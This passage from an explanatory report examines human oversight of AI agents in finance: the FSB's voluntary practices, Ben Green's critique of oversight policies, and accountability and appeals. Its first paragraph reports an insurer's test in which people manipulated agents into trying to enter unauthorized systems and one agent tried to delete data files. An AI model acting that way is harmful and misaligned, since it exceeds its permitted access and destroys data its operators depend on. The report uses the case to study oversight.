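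The final version came out on October 15, 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it contains 12 voluntary practices and covers agents in more detail than the draft did. In one of its cases, a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files. If the insurer had relied on reviewing the agents' finished work, it might have discovered this weakness only after the files were gone.

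Voluntary practices leave firms free to rely heavily on review and do little else. Certavixx Technologies' *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a vendor's reply to the draft, objects that a firm could treat strong practices as making up for weak ones. It proposes that the FSB name failings that nothing else can offset, such as unrestricted access to customers' funds or an untested emergency stop. The Knight Capital and PocketOS incidents support the general point, because people noticed both problems within minutes but could not prevent serious harm. A fixed minimum would be harder to justify for an agent that only summarises documents.

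| Regime | Role of human review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required in addition to testing and risk reduction | Law, but these duties start on December 2, 2027 |
| US guidance on model risk | Closer monitoring can cover a delay in validating conventional models; agents are outside its scope | Final; not enforceable |
| FINRA oversight report | Suggested together with limits and logs | Final; creates no new rules |
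| Singapore's checks on actions | Applies where rules written in advance call for it | Published in July 2026; not binding |
| FSB practices | Extra review can make up for poor performance, often temporarily (June draft) | Final since October 15, 2026; voluntary |

### Whether people can do what the rules expect

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stress that officials can override the algorithm, and others require officials to play a meaningful part in the decision. Green concluded that people generally cannot perform the role these policies assign them.

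Green reached this conclusion by comparing the expectations in the 41 policies with earlier research on how people use algorithms, not by testing officials working under the policies. Much of that research concerned predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The conclusion could therefore be too pessimistic about a well-designed review of an agent's work. But the newer experiments with agents mostly support it, since even the best group of reviewers missed about 40 percent of the errors.

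Green also argues that oversight policies can do harm by creating a false sense of security. Because an official will check the results, an agency may adopt a faulty algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

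Before releasing an agent, a company could apply the first part of this proposal by planting errors and measuring what share its reviewers catch. The AI Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

### Accountability and appeal

A defender of these policies can reply that review has purposes besides catching errors. An official who signs a decision has to answer for it, and a person who loses a benefit or a loan can ask a human to reconsider.

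The argument from accountability is the weaker of the two, because a company remains responsible for its agent's decisions whether or not an employee approves them. The FSB's draft applies the same principle to financial firms, even where machines do most of the monitoring. Approval mainly adds an employee who can take the blame. Jarmak recommends assigning responsibility only to people who have control, and a clerk who must approve hundreds of payments a day has very little. If the clerk is blamed for every missed error, the managers who skipped the tests and set the workload have less reason to run the tests or reduce the workload.

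Appeals are more likely to correct errors, because the person affected can point to a particular mistake and supply missing facts. The reviewer also sees a higher share of wrong decisions. Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 loan applications, 50 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and a tenth of the others do, the bank receives 120 appeals, of which 25, or 21 percent, are justified, compared with 5 percent if someone reviewed every refusal.

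But if the reviewer recognises 60 percent of the justified appeals, they correct only 15 of the 50 errors. Most of the other 35 remain because the applicants never appealed. Telling applicants why they were refused would probably encourage more of them to appeal, and from December 2027 the AI Act will give many people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation.

A bank can offer appeals even if nobody reviews the agent's decisions beforehand, so the value of appeals is not a reason to require approval of every decision. Appeals also don't replace testing, because some succeed too late. For example, a job applicant can prove that the agent rejected them by mistake after the company has already given the job to someone else.
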